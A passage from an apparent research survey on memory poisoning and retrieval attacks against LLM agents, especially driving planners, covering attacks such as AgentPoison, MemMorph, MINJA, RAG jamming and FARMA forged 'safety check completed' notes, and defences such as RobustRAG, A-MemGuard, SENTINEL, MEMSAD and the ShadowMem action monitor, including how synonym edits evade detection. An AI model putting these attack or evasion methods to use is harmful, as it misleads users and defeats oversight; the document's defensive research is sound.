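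None of these newer tests involved driving. They also show that retrieval success alone is a poor guide to harm. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues gave several models the same planted text. With the memory system Letta, GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the text in every case but carried out the attacker's aim in 15% of tasks, while GPT-5.6-Luna retrieved it in 72% of cases and carried out the aim in 46%. With another memory system, Graphiti, GPT-5.4-mini retrieved the text for 38% of the tasks and acted on it in 0.28%.

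Zang and colleagues also measured how often agents did what the attacker wanted without any poisoning, a baseline missing from the AgentPoison results. Across 12 combinations of agent and memory system, mostly on GPT-5.4, this happened in 0.35% of cases. The adapted MINJA attack got its records retrieved in 87.6% of cases and changed behaviour in 48.2%, so almost all of that effect came from the attack.

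### Retrieval without a trigger

A trigger gives the attacker precise control, but somebody has to put it into the later query. An attacker can avoid this by placing the poisoned keys where ordinary queries already fall, which is near 12 degrees in the worked example. However, genuine records lie there too and compete with the poisoned ones to be retrieved.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MemMorph*, aimed their records at the queries an agent was likely to make. They wanted it to choose a risky tool over a safe one, for example to shut down a server at once instead of inspecting its logs. A language model wrote many plausible queries about the situation, and the attackers grouped these into $K$ clusters with centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$. They then edited each record $m$ to raise its similarity to the nearest centre $c$:

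$$J(m) = \frac{\exp\big(c \cdot E(m)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(\mu_k \cdot E(m)/\tau\big)}$$

Because the record is aimed at cluster centres, its retrieval does not depend on the wording of any one query. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the score favours the nearest centre. The attackers kept an edit only if the record remained readable and still steered a local copy of the agent towards the risky tool.

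In one attack, the attacker planted three records for each situation, written as a technical fact, an incident report and a policy, so that they would seem to agree if an agent retrieved all three. The attack was tested on ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o. Its highest success rate in stores with 300 genuine records was 85.9%, but those stores are small compared with Agent-Driver's, which has 23,000 records.

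Without a trigger, a planted record rarely works for queries outside its own subject. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested records meant to change an agent's actions. Agents retrieved them for 94–98% of requests close to the attacker's goal but for only 13–18% of distant ones. The full attack, from planting the record to changing the action, succeeded in 3–66% of cases for close requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5% for distant ones. A trigger can make an agent retrieve the same record whatever the request is about.

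### Crowding out and blocking useful records

An attacker may simply want to stop the agent from retrieving useful records. The search returns only $k$ records, so each planted record it returns takes the place of a genuine one. In the worked example, planted keys at 11, 12 and 13 degrees would fill all three places for the ordinary query at 12 degrees, even if the records contained nonsense. In Srivastava and He's test, MemoryGraft records took 23 of the 48 places. These records contained bad advice and also displaced genuine ones.

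The damage to a driving planner would depend on how much it relies on its examples. Agent-Driver's collision rate rose only slightly when its developers removed its experience records, so crowding them out might make little difference. DiLu drove far worse without examples, so it would probably be affected much more.

In *ER-MIA*, Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on A-Mem and Mem0, using long conversations and questions about them. They planted altered copies of genuine memories, close to the originals in the embedding space. Some copies contradicted the original, some stated that no information on the subject existed, and some contained the same words in random order. The agent retrieved ten records per question. For a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the table gives the fall in the agent's F1 score, which measures word overlap between its answers and the correct ones.

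| Planted copy | A-Mem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | −6.3% | −38.4% |
| Misspelled, meaningless text | −9.1% | −44.3% |
| Contradiction of the original | −10.1% | −50.1% |
| Statement that no information exists | −13.9% | −72.9% |

The first two rows come closest to showing the effect of crowding out alone, since the copies made no false claim. They cut Mem0's score by about two-fifths. Copies that denied having any information did much more damage, and combining these with an instruction to ignore the subject cut Mem0's score by 87.6%. Mem0's score fell by similar amounts with two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-20B. However, all these scores started low, and the Mem0 agent scored only 23.6 out of 100 before any attack.

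When Piehl and colleagues raised the number of records retrieved on Mem0 from 10 to 30, the score without an attack rose slightly, from 23.6 to 25.6, but the score under the denial attack fell from 5.8 to 5.2. The genuine record was presumably more likely to be among 30 results than among 10, so crowding out does not seem to be the whole problem. The model must often have relied on the denial even when the genuine record was retrieved with it. An attacker who plants a copy of every memory doubles the size of the store, which should be easy to notice. Planting one false answer for each targeted question required fewer records and still cut scores by 40–52%.

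A single record can also make a system refuse to answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, called this jamming and tested it on fixed document collections. Their blocker document begins with a copy of the expected question, which makes it very similar to that question. The attacker refines the rest of the text by repeatedly swapping random tokens and keeping whichever version brings the system's reply closest to a refusal.

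The blocker was among the top five results for more than 97% of its target questions and was never retrieved for unrelated ones. One of the collections held 8.8 million documents, so size gave little protection. Systems then stopped answering between 28% and 73% of the questions they had previously answered, depending on the model, the embedder, the collection and the type of refusal.

Four genuine documents usually remained among the five results, and Shafran and colleagues found that the loss of the fifth could not explain the refusals. The blocker document's content caused them, which is consistent with what Piehl and colleagues later found for denials. Models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to jam, perhaps because they refuse more readily. A refusal is also harder to recognise as an attack than a wrong answer, because it contains no claim to check.

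To carry out this attack, the attacker must know the exact question, edit the document repeatedly and query the system after each change. A blocker designed for one model worked on another in at most 19% of cases. The main tests used small open models from 2023 and 2024. When Shafran and colleagues targeted larger models of that period directly, they jammed three of ten questions each on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and one of ten on GPT-4o.

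## How stored experience misleads a planner without an attacker

A planner reads genuine records the same way as planted ones, so genuine ones can also lead it to a bad action. A record may contain a mistake the planner made earlier, or a good decision that does not suit the present scene.

### How a retrieved record becomes an action

Language models tend to continue the patterns in their input, so a planner's next action is likely to resemble the one in the retrieved example. AgentPoison exploits this with records that pair a trigger with a sudden stop.

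Recorded actions made a large difference in a test with a simulated warehouse robot. *MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) matched the robot's camera view to a stored frame from an expert's route and gave the model the next few steps of that route. From the expert's starting point, the robot completed every task when those steps included the expert's actions, but only 49% of tasks when they contained images alone.

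Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this imitation in three agents: Agent-Driver, one that writes code to answer questions about hospital records, and one that classifies attacks on networked devices. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but Agent-Driver showed the same trends with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

Agent-Driver started with 180 records of human driving and planned paths for 2,000 scenes. Xiong and colleagues simplified its search so that the model received only the single most similar record. They then compared the similarity of the scenes with the similarity of the paths, scoring two paths $v_1$ and $v_2$ as

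$$\exp\big(-\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2\big)$$

Identical paths score 1, paths a distance of 1 apart score 0.37, and paths 2 apart score 0.02. As the store grew and the search found closer matches, path similarity rose too. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

The correlation alone does not prove that the planner imitates its records, because similar scenes often call for similar paths anyway. Xiong and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the records. When they added random noise to the paths in the 180 starting records, the planner's performance dropped rapidly within 500 scenes.

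### How errors copy themselves

Suppose a planner takes a bend too wide and saves a record of the drive. At the next similar bend, it retrieves that record, imitates the wide path, adds a small error and saves the result. The store now holds two bad examples for that kind of bend, so later searches are more likely to retrieve one.

To measure this error propagation, Xiong and colleagues ran a second version of each experiment that retrieved the same scenes but replaced the planner's own paths with those of human drivers. The original version did worse from the start, and the gap widened if the agent saved everything or if a language model decided what to save.

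The table shows how the rule for saving records affected all three agents. For Agent-Driver, a plan counts as a success if its average distance from the human path over three seconds is below 2.5 metres. This open-loop measure is lenient, since 2.5 metres is most of a lane's width.

| What the agent saves | Agent-Driver | Hospital records | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 40.53% | 16.89% | 60.25% |
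| Everything | 32.48% | 13.04% | 60.00% |
| What a language model approves | 37.03% | 31.35% | 60.67% |
| What agrees with the correct answer | 50.94% | 38.86% | 63.33% |

Agent-Driver ended with almost the same number of records under the last two rules (1,161 and 1,178), so the 14-point difference comes from which records it kept. The strictest rule requires the correct answer, which in driving means a path close to the human's. A self-driving car has no human path to compare with, so the 50.94% reflects what a very good judge could achieve rather than what a deployed planner would.

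Under that rule, Agent-Driver eventually did slightly better with its own paths as examples than with human ones. So a planner's own records can be useful if something reliable filters them.

Deleting records also helped when the judge was reliable. Xiong and colleagues removed an Agent-Driver record once the planner had retrieved it at least five times and the resulting paths were on average more than 5 metres off. With the strict judge, this raised success from 50.94% to 51.81% and reduced the store to 846 records. The other agents gained more, about 4 percentage points each. Deleting records that the planner rarely retrieved cut its store to 467 records without lowering success. But when a language model judged usefulness, deletion lowered Agent-Driver's success from 37.04% to 34.02%, probably because the judge sometimes removed good examples.

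An error can also remain after the record that introduced it is deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that draw general rules from past tasks. A faulty rule influences later tasks, and the agent then draws new rules from its records of those tasks, so the fault can reappear in a new rule after the old one is deleted. DiLu's corrections, which GPT-4 writes after a crash, could go wrong in this way.

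One proposed remedy is to keep the records of what happened, write fresh guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. On simulated household tasks, discarding the guidance instead of storing it raised success from 26.7% to 54.7% with Llama-4-Scout and from 92.7% to 96.0% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. The evidence that faults in earlier rules caused faults in later ones is weaker, because it consists of statistical associations.

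Storing more experience can eventually do more harm than good. In experiments reported in *Hippo* (2026), agents with several existing kinds of memory improved at first as their stores grew, but then performed worse than an agent with no memory.

### Correct records that no longer fit

Xiong and colleagues also found records that closely resembled new tasks but gave the agent little guidance, because its output on those tasks differed from the output in the record. They call this misaligned experience replay, and they attribute much of the benefit of deletion to removing such records.

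Tang and colleagues tested the same problem with demonstrations they knew to be correct, by changing the robot's starting position or blocking an aisle an expert had used. One version of the robot, called episodic memory, retrieved a short stretch of a route that matched its current view. With one demonstration per task, its success rate fell from 100% at the expert's starting point to 51.7% at a new one. The success rate of a version that received whole routes fell from 95.3% to 46.7%. A robot with no record of earlier tasks succeeded from the new starting point in only 22.3% of cases, so even ill-fitting demonstrations helped overall.

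Robots had trouble recovering from outdated advice when an aisle was blocked. With four demonstrations per task, blocking the aisle reduced the success rate from 66% to 37% for the robot with episodic memory and from 44% to 17.3% for the robot that relied on a written summary of the warehouse. The robot with the summary tried to enter the blocked area in 80.3% of cases. A robot without past experience did so in 64.7% of cases, so memory cannot account for most of these attempts. After trying the blocked area, the robots with route records completed about 30% of their tasks and the robot with the summary completed 15.3%.

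Sometimes the only outdated part of a stored record is the wording of its actions. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of successful household tasks that used an older version of the control commands. The records lowered the success rate from 72.4% to 20.1% with Qwen2.5-14B, and from 78.4% to 59.7% with the newer gpt-5.4-mini.

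Outdated commands in the records did more harm than the records' length. Cutting the records from about 15,400 tokens to 2,000 raised the smaller Qwen model's success rate by only 3 percentage points. Translating the old commands into current ones changed 19 of 877 lines and raised the success rate to 82.1%. A driving planner could have a similar problem if a software update changed the format of its actions but left old records in the store.

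Stored experience can also mislead a planner when a goal or control is reversed but the task looks much the same. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it exactly. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, on a task that an agent without memory solved. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the left and right controls of a game swapped between levels. Anthropic's Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level in all three of its runs. In two of them, it fixed this by rewriting its code so that the direction had to be supplied each time.

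### The misread stop sign

A single road sign may make an old driving record unsuitable. Song and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker falsifies such a detail but leaves the memory unchanged. They ran four driving agents from 2023 and 2024 in CARLA, a driving simulator.

The 46 detection attacks added a false object, removed a real one or changed its label. The 20 tracking attacks moved the recorded position of a vehicle or pedestrian into or out of the car's path. An attack succeeded if it caused a crash or a traffic violation.

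| Agent | Memory of past drives | Detection attacks that succeeded | Tracking attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | Yes | 71.74% | 75% |
| DiLu | Yes | 76.09% | 75% |
| GPT-Driver | No | 30.43% | 80% |
| LLM-Assist | No | 58.70% | 60% |

In one scenario, the car approaches a stop sign on a city street at 43 km/h. The attacker makes the perception software read the sign as a speed limit of 100 km/h. Agent-Driver keeps its speed and cites its memory in its written reasoning: "in similar past experiences, maintaining speed and trajectory was the safe and correct action". The remembered drives came from roads where the car had no reason to stop, so they supported the false reading.

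*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in coding agents, where records of earlier checks could create false certainty that new work was correct.

The other agents' responses show that memory was not the only problem. DiLu decided to accelerate, and the reasoning that Song and colleagues quote mentions only the speed limit and the clear road, not a past drive. GPT-Driver, which has no memory of past drives, noted that the stop sign had changed into a speed limit sign but still did not brake.

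The success rates do not isolate the effect of memory either. On detection attacks, the two agents without memory differ by 28 percentage points, while LLM-Assist and Agent-Driver differ by only 13. On tracking attacks, GPT-Driver did worst. The agents also have different prompts and designs, and DiLu is the only one that does not see earlier moments of the same drive, so it had no view of the stop sign from before the attack.

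Song and colleagues also had to replace the agents' memories because the original records were in a different format. They used similar scenes from their own collection of harmless drives, so the results may differ from what the original memories would have produced. Running Agent-Driver on the same scenes with its memory switched off would have been a more direct test, but they don't report doing this.

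### HUDSON's consistency checks

Song and colleagues blame the failures on three things: memories of harmless drives, prompts that do not help the model handle contradictions, and the assumption that perception is always correct. Their remedy, HUDSON, takes the output of the car's perception software and turns it into a text description covering several moments. A language model then checks the description in three ways:

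- **Over time:** an object should not vanish or change its label from one moment to the next.
- **In space:** a vehicle's or pedestrian's change of position should fit its speed and direction.
- **In context:** an object should suit its surroundings, so a stop sign on a motorway is suspicious.

If something does not fit, the instructions tell the model to use earlier moments to predict where each object should be, and to use that prediction in its decision. In the stop-sign case, HUDSON treats the first reading of the sign as more reliable and slows down.

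Each test contained four moments of correct data followed by three of falsified data. Over 3,300 tests with GPT-4, HUDSON detected 83.27% of the attacks and, by Song and colleagues' count, made a safe decision in 86.36%. The second figure may be slightly too high, because they give 88% for tracking attacks as a group, but their results for the four kinds average 77.5%. Using that average would lower the overall rate to about 83%. With two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-1.1-7B, the overall rates of safe decisions were 73.94% and 80%.

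HUDSON with GPT-4 handled every attack that relabelled or removed an object. It detected 90% of the false stop signs but usually stopped anyway, avoiding an unnecessary stop in only 13.33% of those tests. When the attacker shifted a vehicle's recorded position out of the car's path, HUDSON made a safe decision in only 45% of tests.

The instructions account for most of the improvement. Without them, GPT-4 made a safe decision in 14.54% of tests and flagged no scenes. Agent-Driver and DiLu did better in the earlier experiment, where about a quarter of the attacks on each failed. The two sets of tests differ, but GPT-4's result gives another reason to doubt that removing memory would be enough. HUDSON does not store past drives, so the experiment does not show whether its checks would stop a misleading record from influencing an agent that does. Song and colleagues recommend that agents avoid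 using memory when their input looks falsified, but they did not test this.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged seven of 100 harmless scenes as inconsistent, five of them because the road was empty. All its decisions were safe, though ten were more cautious than necessary.

Speed is a more serious limitation. GPT-4 took an average of 11.8 seconds to respond, and a car at 43 km/h would travel about 140 metres in that time. HUDSON also needs correct data from before the attack, and it made fewer safe decisions when that data covered fewer moments. If a doctored sign fooled the car from the moment it came into view, HUDSON's check for changes over time would find none.

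### Driving tests that change only the memory

Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, made the comparison that Song and colleagues' study lacks. They changed only the memory and kept the language model, scene descriptions and driving tasks the same. Their planner used GPT-4o-mini in a simple motorway simulator. One of the memories they tested was their own reconstruction of DiLu's memory.

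The planner first collected records from eight practice drives, then tried to merge into traffic in 100 test drives. Without memory, it avoided a collision in 51% of the test drives. With the DiLu version of memory and records from one set of practice drives, the rate rose to 67%, but when Jia and Li repeated the experiment with nine other sets, it fell to between 11% and 37%. A more elaborate memory that they designed showed the same pattern. Averaged over all ten sets, each memory lowered the collision-free rate by about 20 percentage points. Records from 40 practice drives gave steadier results, but no significant improvement over having no memory.

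The choice of practice drives could also change how the planner drove overall. In another test, the vehicle ahead gave two warnings by briefly slowing down, then braked hard. The DiLu version crashed in every dangerous run when it used one set of records, while a different set made it avoid the crash but drive so cautiously that it ran out of time. All these records came from ordinary practice.

Replacing the records in the prompt with irrelevant text gave a collision-free rate of 80% on the merging task, and a single sentence advising caution gave 98%. A simple program that always slowed down also reached 98%, so driving slowly accounted for much of this apparent safety. On a measure that also required reasonable speed, irrelevant text gave a score of 29%, compared with 40% for no memory and 67% for the DiLu version with its best set of records.

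Jia and Li's results apply to a weak model in a simple simulator. With Llama-3.3-70B, every method avoided collisions in at least 90% of merges, so memory had little room to help or harm. In small exploratory tests, the DiLu version's memory helped when the planner made one decision every two seconds but did harm when it made three per second. The results still cast doubt on earlier reports of large gains, including Wen and colleagues' results for DiLu, because a benefit measured with one collection of records may disappear with another.

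A newer planner uses memory more selectively. In *XMind*, Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that loosely related records can disturb a sound decision. XMind, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, therefore makes its first decision without looking at past drives. It then retrieves a record of a similar danger and reconsiders only if the record recommends a different action.

XMind also tests its records before storing them. At a critical moment in a practice drive, it simulates each available action under four traffic conditions. It keeps the moment only if at least one action avoids a collision in all four and at least one other leads to an unavoidable collision in two or more. Unlike DiLu's records of uneventful drives, each record therefore shows what would probably have happened if the planner had chosen a different action.

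In simulated motorway traffic, XMind completed 83.3% to 93.3% of drives without a collision, depending on the number of lanes and the density of traffic. DiLu's method completed 46.7% to 73.3% under the same conditions. In a separate test on the busiest road, XMind's success rate was 66.7% when it had only a record of the last few moments and 83.3% when it also had its memory of past dangers. When a language model chose the recommended action without simulating the alternatives, the rate was 78.9%. Guo and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with many different sets of practice drives, so they cannot rule out the kind of luck that Jia and Li found.

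Even tested records sometimes misled XMind on real traffic. Guo and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human drivers in recorded dangerous situations. Memory lowered the estimated risk in two of the three datasets. In the third, which contained 38 cases of hard braking, retrieved records prompted two lane changes and one switch from slowing down to keeping speed. XMind's estimated risk there was 2.01% below the human drivers' when it ran without memory and 1.76% below when it ran with memory. The difference is tiny, but the records all came from a simulator, and some of their guidance did not apply to real roads.

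## Defences when memory is retrieved and used

Software can block a false record after an agent has stored it, either when a search returns it or just before the agent acts on it. Lin and colleagues found that researchers have studied defences at retrieval more than at any other stage.

A check at retrieval can take into account what the record will be used for. For example, a stored rule to deal with urgent-looking emails first seems sensible on its own and does harm only when such an email is a phishing attempt. But as Ouyang and Hou point out, a filter that reads only a record's content still cannot detect a poisoned summary that the agent wrote itself. Perplexity filters and rewording also work on text alone, and they stopped the AgentPoison attack in some tests but not in others.

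### Answering from one record at a time

An agent normally gives the model all the retrieved records together, so one bad record can affect how the model uses the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to prevent this, called isolate-then-aggregate, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. Their system, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question separately from each retrieved passage, or from each small group of passages. Ordinary code then combines the answers. They designed it for document collections, but the same logic applies to experience records.

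When there is a fixed set of possible answers, the code simply counts votes. Free text is harder, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps those that reach the threshold

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where $n$ is the number of passages that produced an answer. The model then answers the question again from the surviving keywords alone. With the default settings for short answers ($\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 3$) and ten answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two of them, so a single poisoned passage cannot introduce a false name by itself. If only five passages produce an answer, the threshold falls to one and the false name gets through.

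Another version runs the model on each passage separately and, as it generates each token, adds up the probabilities for every possible next token. A probability cannot exceed 1, so each passage has only a limited influence on the total.

Voting comes with a guarantee. Suppose that $k'$ of the retrieved records are poisoned, and that among the genuine ones the leading answer has $v_1$ votes and the next has $v_2$. The leading answer is certain to win if

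$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

because each poisoned record adds only one vote to a rival answer. The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned records contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

### Five records with one, three or five poisoned

A driving planner might retrieve five records and choose an action based on each one separately. Every genuine record would lead it to keep its speed, and every poisoned one would lead it to stop.

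| Poisoned records | Votes to keep speed | Votes to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Keeps speed, guaranteed because 4 > 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Stops |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | Stops |

With one poisoned record, the guarantee holds even if one of the four genuine records leads to a different action. The lead shrinks from four votes to two, which is still enough. With two poisoned records, the guarantee holds only if the three genuine records all agree. With three or more, the genuine records can never have a large enough lead.

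When all five records are poisoned, the model has no genuine information to work from, and voting cannot supply any. The vote is also unanimous, so a developer who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would trust this decision more than any other in the table.

The case with three poisoned records corresponds to the triggered query in the earlier seven-record example when $k = 5$. Retrieving all seven would give the four genuine records a majority, but they would match the triggered query poorly, so they might not all support the same action.

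In about four-fifths of triggered scenes on Agent-Driver, all the search results were AgentPoison's records, so RobustRAG could not have helped. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG with web search in mind, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. But an attacker who can write to an agent's memory can add enough similar records to fill the results.

In the main tests, RobustRAG retrieved ten passages, one of them poisoned. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the keyword version with Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for the same model without the defence. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote in one passage. Accuracy was 72% when they ran two attacks, so the worst-case accuracy is between 38% and 72%. The share of answers they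 could prove would stay correct fell as they allowed more poisoned passages, and reached zero at five out of ten. The percentages describe models from 2023, but the voting guarantee does not depend on the model.

### Comparing the reasoning behind each record

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also has the model work from each record separately, but compares its reasoning as well as its answers. For each retrieved record, the model explains how it would handle the request and reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations. Another language model, acting as a judge, writes a consensus plan based on all the chains and checks each chain against it. The agent then ignores any record whose chain does not fit the plan.

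The rejected chains go into a separate store of lessons. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if the plan resembles one of them. This is meant to stop the agent from using a past error as a precedent for later tasks.

Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against AgentPoison with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, and two embedders, DPR and REALM. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish and the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks, first without the defence and then with it.

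| Model and embedder | Medical records: attack success | Medical records: accuracy | General questions: attack success | General questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% | 36.0% → 23.3% | 63.0% → 76.7% |
| Llama 3, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% | 48.1% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 66.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% | 28.2% → 18.0% | 71.1% → 77.3% |
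| Llama 3, REALM | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% | 53.8% → 34.4% | 59.5% → 54.2% |

The abstract of *A-MemGuard* reports that the defence cut attack success by over 95% with minimal drawbacks. The results match that figure only for the retrieval stage on medical records, where the success rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The full attack still succeeded more than a third of the time in two of the four medical set-ups, and accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about 10 percentage points or more in two. The other defences tested mostly did worse. A perplexity filter, for example, left the success rate on medical records at 98–100%.

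In a MINJA attack, an ordinary user gets the agent to write false records to its memory. A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success rate from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

Comparing more records made the defence much stronger. In one medical set-up, raising the number retrieved from two to eight lowered the attack's success rate from 42.1% to 4.3%. The extra records were presumably mostly genuine. If every retrieved record had been poisoned, comparing them could not have exposed the attack.

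The lessons improved performance on ordinary tasks more than security. When Wei and colleagues removed the lesson store, attack success rose only from 36.2% to 40.6%, but accuracy fell from 63.8% to 38.3%. Retrieving too many lessons also lowered accuracy, probably because irrelevant warnings distracted the model.

A-MemGuard assumes that most of the memory is genuine. If most of the retrieved records are poisoned, the genuine ones become the outliers. The agent would then ignore them and might store their correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

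The method also needs more than one record to compare. The adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, has to skip its check when only one record is available. In Agent-Driver, the language model picks a single scene from the search results, so the comparison would have to come before that choice.

A correct record can be an outlier too. Suppose a planner retrieves records of five drives past a row of parked cars. Four were uneventful, but in the fifth a child ran into the road. Only the fifth record supports slowing down, but it may be the most useful of the five.

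### When one source writes the majority

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, July 2026) introduced an attack called FARMA that exploits this weakness. The attacker stores forged notes in which the agent seems to record that it has already completed a required safety check, then adds more notes that cite the earlier ones.

The FARMA attack was tested on a medical-records agent with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, with 50 trials in each set-up. It succeeded in every trial, with or without the A-MemGuard defence. On GPT-4o-mini, A-MemGuard lowered the success rate only from 52% to 46% for a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% for a shopping agent. These two agents could see search results or product listings when making decisions, which gave them evidence against the forged notes.

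The test was difficult for A-MemGuard because the attacker could write directly to the store and label forged notes as the agent's own verified work. Runs without an attack started from an empty memory, so the forged notes may also have had few or no genuine records to compete with.

Agreement between records is useful evidence only if the records come from independent sources. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being compromised. If five independent sources each wrote one of the retrieved records, the chance that at least three are false is about 0.9%. If one source wrote all five, that chance is 10%, the same as for a single record, even though the other four make the claim look well established.

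A developer could therefore give each source one vote, however many records it has written. RobustRAG can already handle passages in groups, although it groups them by position in the search results rather than by origin. Grouping by origin would require reliable provenance labels, and FARMA's attacker forges these. An attacker might also use several accounts to get several votes. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das try to detect this from the records' metadata, arguing that coordinated writing leaves traces there even when the content looks harmless.

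Karamchandani and colleagues' own defence, SENTINEL, examines each record before the agent saves it. After some simpler filters, it looks for five signs of forgery:

- The record reads like the agent's own reasoning but comes from an outside source.
- It cites more earlier cases than the store contains.
- It uses many stock phrases typical of forged notes.
- It claims a perfect success rate over a large number of cases.
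- It follows the rigid format of a template.

SENTINEL scores each sign from 0 to 1 and rejects the record if the average is above 0.5, so at least three signs must be present for a rejection. FARMA's success rate fell to 0% on the medical and shopping agents and to 6% on the question-answering agent. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 genuine reasoning records.

This result is weak evidence about other forgeries, because Karamchandani and colleagues compiled the list of stock phrases from FARMA's own templates. In a preliminary test, the check gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and reworded the notes. Checking the cited number of earlier cases against the store is sounder because it tests a claim rather than the wording, but an attacker can leave the number out. PoEM, the protected log of completed checks that Rahman and Kim proposed, avoids the problem because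 it doesn't rely on the content of the notes.

### Records that lie suspiciously close to queries

An agent will retrieve a poisoned record only if the record lies close to the victim's query in the embedding space. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) uses this closeness as a warning sign. It checks a record before it is stored, but judges it by how it would behave in a later search.

MEMSAD keeps a list $H$ of recent queries. For a new record $c$, it averages the similarity to the closest query and the mean similarity to all of them:

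$$s(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{q \in H} \text{sim}(c, q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\underset{q \in H}{\text{mean}}\;\text{sim}(c, q)$$

It also computes this score for a set of records known to be genuine, which gives a mean $\hat\mu$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$. It rejects the new record if

$$s(c) > \hat\mu + \kappa\hat\sigma$$

with $\kappa = 2$ in the main tests. If genuine records scored 0.30 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the limit would be 0.40. A record with a similarity of 0.80 to one query and 0.20 to the average query would score 0.50, so MEMSAD would reject it.

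Gowda proves that if an attacker gradually moves a record's embedding to lower its highest similarity to any query, the record also becomes harder to retrieve, because the search ranks records by the same similarity. The proof assumes that embeddings can change smoothly. It fully covers only the "closest query" half of the score and needs a further assumption to cover the combined score.

A second result guarantees detection when the poisoned record is closer to the victim's query than any known genuine record is, by a large enough margin. The guarantee also requires that the victim's query be in the list and not be unusual. Gowda notes that a user working with the attacker could break this condition by filling the list with specially designed queries.

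The proof has a gap because real text changes one word at a time, and an attacker can replace a word with a synonym that barely moves the embedding. Gowda simulated an attacker who knew the detector's settings and replaced four or five words per record on average. Between 80% and 100% of the poisoned records evaded detection, depending on the attack, and the agent retrieved them as often as before. Their similarity scores fell by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the synonyms can only have helped records that were already near the detection limit. Many of the other records that evaded detection would probably have done so without the synonyms.

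Even without synonyms, MEMSAD missed most poisoned records in the main test, which used a store of 1,000 synthetic records. It caught 40% of MINJA's records and 20% of InjecMEM's, with no false alarms. It caught none of AgentPoison's records when Gowda calibrated it on ordinary queries, but all of them when he calibrated it on queries containing the trigger. Those records had a similarity of about 0.78 to queries with the trigger and about 0.45 to queries without it. A defender would not normally have queries containing the trigger until the attack had begun.

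Adding a check on character patterns raised detection of InjecMEM from 20% to 60%, and from 0% to 40% when words were replaced with synonyms. Gowda also tested a combination of three other checks, without MEMSAD, that caught every poisoned record with no false alarms. One of them, which looks for a hidden watermark placed in all legitimate records, achieved the same result alone. The watermark check fails without warning if the agent saves records automatically by a route that the watermarking software doesn't control.

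The rule also penalises some useful records, because a genuine note that answers a question the user often asks will lie close to many recent queries, just as a poisoned one does. The rule raised no false alarms on synthetic records, but that does not establish how often it would in a real assistant.

### Following the agent's actions over time

A defence can also monitor the agent's actions instead of its stored records. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ShadowMem, a defence against attacks that spread a harmful task over several harmless-looking steps. In one example, the agent finds a confidential strategy document, looks up an outside contact and emails the document to that person. The last step reveals the leak only when it is seen together with the first two.

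ShadowMem keeps its own short notes about security, separate from the agent's memory. Before each action, a memory manager $M$ updates the notes $m$ with what happened in the previous step $s$, and a judge $J$ uses them to approve or reject the proposed action $a$:

$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1}), \qquad d_t = J(a_t \mid m_t)$$

The notes record what the user wanted, any warning signs and any resemblance to known attacks. In the email example, the judge approved the first two steps and blocked the third. One small model, Qwen3-4B, does both jobs after training on examples of normal and attacked tasks.

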